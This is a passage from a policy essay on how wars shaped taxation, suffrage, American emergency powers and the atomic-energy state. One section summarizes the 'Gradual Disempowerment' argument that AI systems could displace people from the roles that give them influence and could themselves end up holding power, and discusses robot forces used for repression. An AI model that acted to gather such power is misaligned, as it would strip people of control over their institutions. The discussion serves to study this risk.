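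These taxes lasted for decades after the wars, but not indefinitely. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich* reports Scheve and Stasavage's view that supporters of high taxes lost ground as memories of the wars faded. Smaller wars have not revived the argument for high taxes. In their 2010 article, Scheve and Stasavage had already limited that argument to wars in which a large part of the population fights.

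### Votes for service, or votes to prevent revolt

Britain's 1918 reform looks like the same bargain applied to the vote. Parliament enfranchised all men from the age of 21 and servicemen from 19. It also dropped the one-year residence requirement, which would have excluded many soldiers, and took the vote away from conscientious objectors for five years. Women's wartime work may also have helped them win the vote. Arnsbarger (2023), in *The Political Economy of Women's Suffrage and World War I*, found that a 3.65-percentage-point increase in American women's employment between 1910 and 1920 was associated with a 14-point increase in political support for the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote nationwide.

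Britain made women wait until they were 30 to vote, although many who had filled shells in the munitions factories were younger. Its reform process had arguably begun in 1912, before the First World War. The war also cannot explain women's suffrage in most of the world. *Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) finds that in 44 percent of the countries that enfranchised women, they gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. In those countries, reform depended on whether politicians facing competition expected women to support their party.

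For working-class men, the main rival explanation is fear of revolution. Przeworski assembled data on voting rules around the world since representative institutions began, and concluded that the poorer classes won the vote by fighting for it. The size of the military, he writes, "never matters". He also tested the growth of the military in the following year, in case governments extended the vote before they mobilized, and got the same result. Some countries even barred soldiers from voting, a rule he found in force for 1,003 country-years. One of his results does support the idea of a bargain that exchanged votes for military service, because countries were much more likely to lower the voting age just after a war.

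Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, ran a stronger test on European countries between 1820 and 1938. The threat of revolution is hard to observe, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, since these might inspire radicals and frighten elites at home. One more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a two-percentage-point rise in the share of men who could vote and 75 percent higher odds of a suffrage reform. An unmeasured cause shared across countries might explain both the revolutions and the reforms, but it would have to be 2.5 to 5.9 times as strong as all the factors they measured to account for the whole result.

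The timing of reforms around 1918 also supports the view that governments extended the vote because they feared revolution. The Netherlands, Sweden and Norway all did so after the Russian revolution of 1917, and none of them had fought in the First World War, although the Dutch kept a large army mobilized throughout. Still, Aidt and Jensen find some evidence that war itself prompted reform. The two explanations are hard to separate, because Russia's revolution grew out of the war and a government that has just trained millions of men to use rifles has more to fear from a revolt. Military service probably gave ordinary men a claim to the vote that politicians could accept, and politicians acted on it because refusing was dangerous.

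Conscription without democracy was also common. Prussia drafted men under a universal law from 1813, but until 1918 it weighted votes for its own parliament by taxes paid. German men could vote for the imperial parliament from 1871, but that parliament could not dismiss the government. The Soviet Union mobilized millions in the Second World War, and Stalin relaxed his treatment of the Orthodox Church in 1943, but he did not allow free elections. Communist China introduced universal conscription in 1953 and has never held a competitive national election.

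These cases show that mass armies do not automatically produce democracy. The cases are consistent with a weaker claim by Onorato and colleagues, that mass mobilization calls for equal rights, whether those rights are broad or narrow. The researchers give the example of China's land reform, which abolished landlords' privileges in the 1940s. They also found that democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their population under arms. A ruler with an effective secret police could evidently raise an army without offering the vote, though perhaps a slightly smaller one.

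### If rulers need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to AI. It argues that humanity could lose control of its institutions step by step, without a sudden takeover, because machines would take over the roles that give people influence. The argument covers the economy and culture as well as states, and includes the possibility that AI systems, rather than a human elite, end up with the power. The part about states rests on four premises.

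1. Governments serve the public partly because they depend on it for labor, taxes and military service.
2. AI and the machines it runs could come to supply the labor, the tax base and the fighting.
3. A government that no longer depends on the public has less reason to serve it.
4. Elections and other formal rights would not make up for the loss, because they too work better when the government needs people's cooperation.

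Rivalry makes the second premise more likely to be true. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist replacing people will eventually lose out to those who don't, and a government that fears a foreign state has an extra reason not to resist.

Support for the first premise is mixed, because mass armies clearly affected taxes but their effect on the vote is disputed. Kulveit and colleagues cite Tilly on states' need for soldiers and taxpayers, and treat public schooling as another response to the state's dependence on its people. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite on schools, found that governments often expanded schooling after internal conflict to teach obedience. A ruler who depends on the public can indoctrinate people as well as give them rights.

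Cruise missiles and nuclear weapons may already have replaced soldiers, but such substitution has limits. Ukraine relies heavily on drones, yet it lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024. Replacing workers would be a much larger change. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. A large and lasting fall in that share would be a sign that AI was replacing workers.

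Oil states offer a rough test of the third premise, since they can live off oil revenue instead of taxing workers. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, makes this comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily on public jobs and services, though most people there lack political power. The comparison therefore suggests that a government living off AI might keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has kept both its welfare state and its elections, so institutions built before a windfall can survive it. The proposed tax could pay for people's incomes, but it would not fully solve the problem because it would also make the government more dependent on AI for revenue.

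The end of the draft is relevant to the fourth premise. Britain stopped conscripting in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. Top tax rates fell a long way in both countries, so formal rights lasted much longer than high taxes on the rich. But both governments still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, and neither has yet reached the point of not needing them in any role.

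*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption matters for the bargain because the transition itself could be disruptive. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP. If AI put many people out of work, falling sales, strikes and riots might force firms and governments to make concessions well before they could manage without the public.

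### Robots and the threat of revolt

AI could also weaken the leverage people get from the threat of revolution, which may have won them the vote and does not depend on their being useful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build police and military forces of completely loyal drones and robots to suppress uprisings.

The model behind Aidt and Jensen's study shows why this matters. An elite that faces a likely revolt can share power permanently or pay to put the revolt down. It prefers to share power if

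c > (A − D) / (1 − β)

where c is the cost of repression, A and D are what the elite gets each year under autocracy and under democracy, and β is the weight it gives to next year relative to this one. (Aidt and Jensen write σ for c.) Suppose that democracy would cost the elite 2 units a year and that β is 0.9. Sharing power then costs 20 units in total. If repression costs 25, the elite extends the vote. If robots bring the cost down to 10, it sends in the robots.

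Repression is difficult today largely because rulers have to rely on people, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing soldiers with automated forces creates a different risk for the ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that such forces could make coups easier, and that a successful cyberattack can give the attacker control of a country's military power. A ruler with an automated army would depend less on soldiers and more on whoever writes, secures and updates its software.

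### A bargain with firms

States that compete through AI would still need investors, taxpayers and the few companies that supply the chips, data centers and engineers. Those companies can ask for something in return and may even refuse the military's terms, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the Department of War.

These companies may well gain influence that other people lose. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists ways people can put pressure on companies, including strikes, lawsuits and consumer choice, and argues that AI weakens strikes when software manages workers individually and breaks up their collective bargaining. Governments keep stronger tools, such as regulation, antitrust law, taxes and control over purchasing. A president who needs a company's models can also threaten its contracts, so each depends on the other. Engineers have leverage while their skills are scarce, but they could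 lose it if AI takes over more of its own development.

Bargaining with firms might still restrain an executive, as bargaining with taxpayers restrained English kings, but its effect on everyone else is less certain. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that people who supply money and equipment ask for secure property and a say over taxes, and that rulers share the vote only when they need large numbers of people. Parliament firmly controlled the crown's taxes after 1688, but most of the men who paid duties on beer and salt could not vote in parliamentary elections until the late nineteenth century, and women could not vote on equal terms until 1928.

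## American emergency powers from 1917 to the present

The wars that led to the draft and steep taxes on the rich also gave American presidents emergency powers, which they may use only in a declared crisis or war. Since 1917 presidents have used such powers to run railroads, fix prices, detain citizens and set tariffs. They gave up most of their direct control over industry within a few years of each war, but many of the laws that authorized it stayed in force, and later presidents found new uses for them.

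### Railroads, factories and enemy trade

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the army, the navy and the Allies were bidding against each other for the same goods. Woodrow Wilson's administration created the War Industries Board that July to decide which orders factories should fill first. Wilson strengthened it in March 1918 and put the financier Bernard Baruch in charge. A firm that refused to cooperate risked losing its fuel or rail transport, and the army could commandeer its plant. But the board had little legal authority of its own, so Baruch mostly bargained with companies. They received prices high enough to keep inefficient producers in business, which gave the efficient ones large profits. Wilson dissolved the board within two months of the armistice.

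President Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917, when freight was piling up on the way to the eastern ports. Congress guaranteed the owners their average annual income from three earlier years and required the government to return the lines within a set time after the peace. Rail unions campaigned for permanent public ownership, but Congress refused, and the owners got their railroads back in March 1920. The law that returned them also gave a federal commission new authority over minimum rates, mergers and the sale of railroad securities, so the government regulated the railroads more closely than it had before the war.

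The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the president control financial dealings with enemy countries, and the government relied on it for decades after the First World War. Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the nation's banks in March 1933, when the country was not at war. Within days, Congress approved his action and extended the act to peacetime emergencies. Richard Nixon's lawyers later cited it in court to defend a 10 percent surcharge on imports he had imposed in 1971.

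### Price control and internment in the Second World War

Congress passed the First War Powers Act in December 1941 and the Second in March 1942. Together they let Roosevelt reorganize federal agencies, allocate materials and requisition property. A separate law let the Office of Price Administration fix prices and rents across most of the economy, and the agency also rationed food and fuel. Producers disliked these controls, as did many consumers once the war was over. Harry Truman lifted nearly all of them in November 1946, days after his party lost control of Congress, though some rent controls lasted into the 1950s.

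The number of Americans who owed income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and from 1943 employers deducted the tax from wages. Later governments cut the wartime rates but kept the mass tax and the deductions. This probably mattered more to the federal government's everyday capacity than any of the powers that lapsed.

In February 1942 Roosevelt signed an order letting the army exclude anyone it chose from areas it named. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, around two thirds of them American citizens, and held most of them in guarded camps. The outside danger was real, since Japan had already attacked Pearl Harbor, but officials had no good evidence that these people were disloyal. Some of the farm groups lobbying for their removal competed with Japanese American growers.

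Hawaii was closer to Japan than the mainland was, and more than a third of its people had Japanese ancestry, yet the army detained only a small fraction of them. The islands' economy could not have run without their labor. This fits the argument that people are safer from a government that needs them, although all of Hawaii's residents lived under martial law until 1944.

Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, refused to leave his home. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three, reasoning that the power to protect the country must match the danger. Justice Robert Jackson argued in dissent that a military order lasts no longer than the emergency, but that once the Court approves it, the principle behind it is available to any later official who can claim an urgent need.

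The government let Japanese Americans return to the West Coast from January 1945. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction because officials had withheld intelligence that contradicted their claims, and in 1988 Congress apologized and gave each survivor $20,000. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in 2018 that the Supreme Court's 1944 ruling against Korematsu had been wrong from the start. These later corrections restored rights in principle, but the first came nearly four decades after the camps closed.

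### Korea and the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. Congress modeled it on the War Powers Acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020). Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history of the act for the US Army, recounts that the original act let the president put defense orders ahead of others, allocate materials, requisition equipment, pay for new plants and control wages and prices.

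Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition powers and wage and price controls lapse by 1953. Three of the act's original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them first. Title III provides loans, grants and purchase commitments to expand production. Title VII includes powers to collect information from businesses, form agreements with industry and block certain corporate deals.

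Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times. Congress has let those provisions lapse at least twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and for several weeks in the fall of 2025. Four sections never expire, including the one on voluntary agreements among companies. Trump invoked that section in June 2026 to speed up munitions production during the war with Iran, as CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

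While some of the Defense Production Act's powers were disappearing, Congress gradually widened the act's meaning of "national defense", which now includes energy supplies and preparation for natural disasters. Presidents have used the act to speed up deliveries of baby formula and to pay for clean energy equipment. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Joe Biden used the act to make AI developers report on their largest models, and the Department of War later threatened to use it against Anthropic. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls it a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties have used. These varied uses support his description, although Congress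 must still fund subsidies under Title III.

### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman feared that the army in Korea would run short of ammunition, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He could instead have used a 1947 labor law to ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days. Congress had considered including a power to seize plants in that law but rejected it. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. He returned the mills at once, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

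Courts now rely mainly on Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and distinguished three situations.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, openly or by implication | At its greatest, because he has his own powers plus those Congress can delegate | Price control under the 1942 law |
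| Neither authorized nor ruled out the action | Uncertain, and dependent on circumstances | Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court) before Congress had acted |
| Ruled out the action, openly or by implication | At its lowest, because he has only his own powers, minus any that Congress holds over the matter | The steel seizure |

As attorney general, Jackson had defended Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant. He later prosecuted Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. In his *Youngstown* opinion, he noted that German governments had used the Weimar constitution's emergency article more than 250 times in thirteen years, and he wrote that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

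*Youngstown* made it harder for presidents to claim emergency powers without a statute, so their lawyers had reason to search old statutes for words that might authorize what the president wanted to do. In 1981 the Court made such authority easier to find when it upheld Ronald Reagan's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, which carried out a hostage deal Jimmy Carter had made. No statute expressly allowed the suspension, but Congress had long accepted similar actions. The limits on a president therefore depend heavily on how loosely Congress has written its laws and how willing judges are to read permission into them.

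### Testing the ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), Robert Higgs set out a five-stage theory of the ratchet effect. Government grows at its normal rate, expands quickly when a crisis arrives, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks when it ends, and then resumes normal growth from a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. Because government was already growing before 1917, its size after the war should be compared with what it would have been without the war. Nobody can observe that directly, so a simpler test compares federal spending before, during and after each war.

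| War | Spending before, as a share of GDP | Peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | about 1.5% (1916) | about 24% (1919) | about 3% (1927) |
| Second World War | about 10% (1940) | about 43% (1944) | about 11% (1948) |
| Korean War | about 15% (1950) | about 20% (1953) | about 16% (1956) |

These approximate figures come from the federal budget's historical tables and, for the years before 1930, from later estimates of GDP. Spending fell most of the way back after every war. The First World War left it about 1.5 percentage points higher, a small increase beside the wartime peak but enough to double the government's share of the economy. About a quarter of federal spending in 1927 went to interest, mostly on debt from the war.

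The largest lasting rise in federal spending in this period came from the Great Depression, not foreign rivalry. Spending grew from about 3 percent of GDP in 1930 to about 10 percent in 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War. At least on these dates, the Depression added more to peacetime spending than either world war. A supporter of the bellicist thesis can point out that Roosevelt's response to the Depression borrowed from wartime precedents, including the Trading with the Enemy Act, and that he chose a former official of the War Industries Board to run his industrial recovery program.

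U.S. military spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in 1950 to 14 percent in 1953, as the Korean War ended, and was still about 10 percent several years later. Total government spending rose much less because other programs took a smaller share. The rivalry with the Soviet Union continued after the armistice, so no president had an obvious moment to return military spending to its old level. Hall (2025), introducing a symposium on Higgs's work, describes an extension of Higgs's model to such "compounded" crises, in which several real or perceived emergencies together add to the growth of government.

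According to the Independent Institute, which publishes an edition of his book, Higgs estimated that by conventional measures the federal government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900. Higgs thought spending was a poor guide because a government can gain authority over private decisions without spending much, so he would look instead at which powers survived.

| Power | What happened to it |
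|---|---|
| Running the railroads (1917) | Congress ended it in 1920 but tightened regulation |
| Trading with the Enemy Act (1917) | Presidents kept it and used it in peacetime until Congress limited it to wartime in 1977 |
| Price control (1942) | Truman ended most of it in 1946; Congress revived it for Korea and let it lapse in 1953 |
| Excluding Japanese Americans (1942) | The government ended it in 1945; Congress apologized in 1988 |
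| Deducting income tax from wages (1943) | Congress kept it |
| Putting defense orders first (1942 and 1950) | Congress keeps renewing it |

Presidents tended to lose powers that burdened organized groups every day. Railroad owners wanted their property back, and meat producers wanted higher prices. Few people campaign to repeal a law that nobody is using, because it doesn't burden anyone. Tax withholding has lasted despite the burden it imposes because it brings in money that both parties want to spend.

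### How Congress lost its veto over emergencies

In the early 1970s, a special Senate committee found that the United States was still under four national emergencies, the oldest dating from Roosevelt's bank closures in 1933. Together they gave the president access to about 470 emergency provisions in federal law. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, as *Senate Report 118-316* explains. The act ended presidents' powers under the old declarations and set rules for new ones.

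*Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, lists three safeguards in the act. An emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. Both houses of Congress must consider every six months whether to end it. They could also end it at any time by a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature.

The Supreme Court removed that last safeguard in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa. The executive branch decided to let him stay, but the House of Representatives overruled it under a law that allowed either house to do so alone. The Court held that Congress can override an executive decision only by passing a law, which both houses must approve and the president can veto. Congress had put similar vetoes in its laws on war powers and arms sales, and the Niskanen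 Center, a Washington think tank, notes that the ruling invalidated them all.

In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, ending an emergency over the president's objection now takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, up from 51 and 218. The act's fast-track procedures still let a simple majority bring a resolution to a final vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). In 2019 majorities in both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but only because Biden agreed to sign the resolution.

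By 2020, presidents from Carter onward had declared 57 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, and 34 were still active, according to Manne and Weinberger's *Trust the Process* (2020). They thought that all but four could hardly be called emergencies. Many declarations only support sanctions on particular foreigners, so the count exaggerates the effect on Americans. Even so, as of 2019 Congress had never held the six-month reviews the act requires, and the Project On Government Oversight counts more than 130 powers that a declaration makes available.

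### The Supreme Court and the 2025 tariffs

Presidents impose most of these sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which took over the peacetime role of the Trading with the Enemy Act. To use it, a president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. He may then block or regulate many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In 2025 Trump became the first president to use the act for tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, and taxed imports from almost every country. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

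Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. Roberts wrote for the majority that many federal laws use the word "regulate", and that the government could not name one in which the word included a power to tax.

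According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), the six justices disagreed about whether to apply the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of exceptional economic or political importance. Roberts and two colleagues applied the doctrine and refused to exempt emergency laws from it. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, argued that tariffs are a normal way to regulate imports and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

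The ruling was the most important judicial limit on emergency economic powers since *Youngstown*, but the Court did not decide whether a trade deficit is an emergency, and it left intact the president's power to block or regulate transactions. The ruling therefore protects Congress's control over taxes much better than its control over regulation. A future president who used IEEPA or the DPA to direct AI companies, without taxing them, could argue that most of the majority's reasoning does not apply.

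Trump replaced the tariffs with a 10 percent global tariff under a 1974 trade law. A divided trade court ruled against it in May, but an appeals court suspended the decision, according to The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026). The tariff then expired because the 1974 law allows only 150 days unless Congress votes to extend it. That limit is far stronger than the one in the National Emergencies Act, which lets the president renew an emergency himself and leaves it to Congress to stop him. The law professor Bruce Ackerman has proposed a similar requirement for Congress to approve extensions of emergency powers in general.

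### Courts and democracies under emergency

*The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) gives broader evidence of how judges usually behave in a crisis than one year of tariff litigation can. It examined every civil rights and liberties case the Supreme Court decided over about six decades. It matched wartime cases with similar peacetime cases, so that a change in the kinds of cases would not be mistaken for a change in how the justices ruled. In wartime the justices were substantially more likely to rule against people claiming rights. But this effect appeared only in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals, and not in cases about the war itself.

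*The Effect of War on the Supreme Court* offers a possible explanation. In war cases, justices may ask whether the president and Congress followed the proper process instead of weighing rights against security. *Youngstown* fits this description well, since the Court asked whether Congress had authorized the seizure. *Korematsu* fits less well, because the justices openly discussed how much the danger could excuse. War cases are also fairly rare, which makes an effect among them harder to detect.

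In cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the United States, a cabinet secretary or the president was a party, Supreme Court justices were about 8 percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars. The shift may not last long. Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative on civil liberties and criminal appeals after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms. Precedents from those terms can outlast the shift, and Epstein and colleagues advise judges to give wartime precedents less weight in peacetime.

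Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) studied 60 countries between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The version published in 2021 gives 75 percent. Both figures are relative. If, hypothetically, 4 in 100 democracies eroded in a year without an emergency, the estimates would imply between 6 and 7 in 100 in a year with one.

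Cause and effect are hard to separate. A country may declare an emergency because its democracy is already in trouble, or a leader may declare one in order to weaken the courts. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney call emergencies both a symptom and a possible accelerator of democratic decline. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, they applied their result to the border wall but noted that American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's, which had collapsed after emergency rule. The comparison of emergencies also covers very different measures, from mass arrests to sanctions on foreign bank accounts.

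### Posner and Vermeule's defense of emergency discretion

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think worries about emergency powers are exaggerated. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments always trade some liberty for security, and that the best balance changes when danger rises. In their view, courts have good reason to defer to the executive in a crisis because it has more information than judges and can act faster, unless it is more prone to error then than at other times.

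Posner and Vermeule also doubt the ratchet effect, because they find the usual explanations for why governments can expand powers in a crisis but cannot reduce them afterwards weak. Their later book, *The Executive Unbound* (2010), argues that Congress and the courts can no longer control a modern executive by law, but that politics still constrains it. Presidents need public support and may limit themselves to win trust, for example by appointing members of the other party.

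The end of price control in 1946 supports Posner and Vermeule's reliance on the political process, since voters and producers forced Truman to lift the controls when no court did. Internment counts against it. David Cole, a civil liberties lawyer, replied to them that majorities tend to accept emergency measures when the burdens fall on minorities and foreigners. Federal law barred Japanese immigrants from becoming citizens, so many of the older people in the camps could not vote, and the political process gave them almost no protection.

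Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, disputed the assumption that rules slow down a good response. Emergency room staff follow strict protocols because people under pressure make mistakes, and he thought governments need rules for the same reason. In *Korematsu*, requiring the government to show the judges all its intelligence would have exposed a bad decision without delaying any military operation. Aziz Huq, a law professor, argued that law and politics cannot be neatly separated, since voters and members of Congress often use legal limits to judge when a president has gone too far.

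Some critics think the debate focuses too much on formal emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics.

Secrecy is another problem for the view that politics will restrain the executive. After September 11, George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to monitor some Americans' international communications without warrants. The *New York Times* learned of the program but withheld the story for about a year at the administration's request, and published it in December 2005. Voters did not know about the program when they reelected Bush in November 2004. In 2008 Congress authorized much of the surveillance by statute, with limited court supervision.

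## Atomic energy and the Cold War state

During the world wars, the US government mostly directed existing industries, but it created a new one in secret to build the atomic bomb. After the war, Congress outlawed private ownership of the key materials and plants. No other case comes closer to a state taking over a single decisive technology. The Cold War also shows how a long rivalry affects a democracy when the main rivals never fight each other directly.

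### How the Manhattan Project hid its money

In 1939 a letter signed by Albert Einstein warned Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The army took over the American research in 1942. Its Manhattan Project, led by General Leslie Groves, turned the research into an industry of reactors, separation plants and closed towns. The fear of Germany was sincere but exaggerated. According to an official Department of Energy history (2010), the Germans had made little progress, though the Allies did not learn this until an intelligence mission in 1944.

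By then the project's leaders had another reason to continue, as their aim had changed from beating Germany to staying ahead of every other country. Two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, argued that the future of the United States would be much safer if it "continues to lead" in atomic weapons.

Groves had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, told Stimson in a memo that the War Department took the money from funds Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production", a budget line that Patterson supervised. When the department needed more, he and General George Marshall testified off the record to a House subcommittee. They mentioned the project in general terms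 and said it was the reason for the large sums.

In 1944 Congress authorized $800 million for the bomb through an innocuous clause. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says only eight legislators knew what the money was for, though another account says seven. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* recounts that congressional leaders told other members the spending was part of the war effort and could not be questioned. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, asked about the project's expenses until Stimson persuaded him to stop. Roosevelt did not tell Truman about the bomb even after Truman became vice president. Truman learned of it in April 1945, when Roosevelt died and left him to decide how to use it.

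The secrecy was never complete. Patterson observed that members of Congress had heard a good deal about the Manhattan Project from their constituents, which was hard to avoid with about 120,000 people working on it. Aftergood (2014), who studies government secrecy, notes that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. But members who had heard rumors could not debate the project in public or judge whether it was worth the money. Aftergood regards it as the template for later secret programs, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

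### A government monopoly with a civilian in charge

After Hiroshima, the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy with little supervision. Scientists from the Manhattan Project lobbied against it. Congress instead passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which provided for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material" (the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb). A new Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians took over the army's plants and laboratories at the start of 1947. Private companies could still run the plants under contract, as DuPont and Union Carbide had done during the war, but they could not own the material.

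The act also created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which covered information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power. Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment it came into existence until the commission released it. The government interpreted this rule as applying even to ideas that a private citizen had worked out alone.

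The government tried to enforce that reading in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer had pieced the design together without access to classified documents. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar information. The courts therefore never settled whether such a sweeping rule is constitutional.

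Congress had more control over atomic energy after the war than during it. The Senate had to approve the commissioners, who had to keep a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed". The committee's members learned the subject well enough to challenge officials on technical details, but they did not use this knowledge to slow the arms race. The committee's first chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb when most of the commission opposed it. A legislature can evidently regain a role in decisions about a secret technology and still want more of the technology than the executive does.

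The commission's control over secrets also gave it power over the people who knew them. In 1954 it revoked Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. He had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs and had later advised against a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. The government did not void that decision until 2022.

### Private reactors after 1954

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets design information. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* gives more weight to the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, after which extreme secrecy seemed obsolete. Withholding nuclear knowledge from American companies did little good once the country's main rival had it.

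Rivalry then became an argument for letting private firms into the nuclear power industry. Supporters of a new law warned that the Soviets or the British would be first to generate useful nuclear power and would win friends abroad by sharing it. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress declared that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military uses and allowed companies to own reactors under federal license. The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964.

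Companies had bargaining power because the government wanted their investment. Many would not build reactors while a single accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident and promised that the government would cover $500 million of it. The public took on much of the risk without gaining any new say over the technology.

The government gave up its strict monopoly on civilian atomic energy, where private money was useful, after only eight years, but it still has a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Restricted Data category also remains in the 1954 act, although officials have since released a great deal of information.

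### The president's authority to use nuclear weapons

An American president can order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress, the cabinet or the military, though no statute clearly grants this power. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, people often cite the act as the only formal legal basis for the power, but it does not mention the use of nuclear weapons. The act lets the president direct the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, but does not specify who may fire them.

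Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the generals. Under the order in effect in early August 1945, the army could drop more atomic bombs as soon as they were ready. On August 10, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman halted the atomic bombings and required his express permission for another. A 1948 policy confirmed that the decision belonged to the president. Soviet missiles later provided a second justification, because they could reach the United States in about half an hour, before Congress could even meet.

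In practice the president's control was less exclusive than the principle suggests. Dwight Eisenhower authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Officers can also refuse an order they consider unlawful, though no official has the right to veto a lawful one. Since 2016 some members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a president uses nuclear weapons first. None of their bills has passed, and the president still holds this authority more than three decades after the Soviet Union dissolved.

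### Did the bomb enlarge the presidency?

In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argues that the atomic bomb expanded presidential power far beyond nuclear command. In his account, presidents learned from the Manhattan Project how to run large programs without telling Congress, and the bomb then kept the country on permanent alert. Because a president could start a nuclear war alone, he seemed to have no need to ask permission for smaller uses of force. Americans began to treat him as commander in chief of the whole nation, although the Constitution makes him commander only of the armed forces. Wills argues that Congress lost its power over war because it had accepted the president's control of nuclear weapons.

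The timing gives him some support. Congress has not declared war since 1942, and Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking for a declaration. But Truman justified that decision by citing the United Nations Charter and his general powers as commander in chief. Presidents had also sent forces abroad without a declaration many times before 1945, and Congress later authorized several wars by resolution, including those against Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

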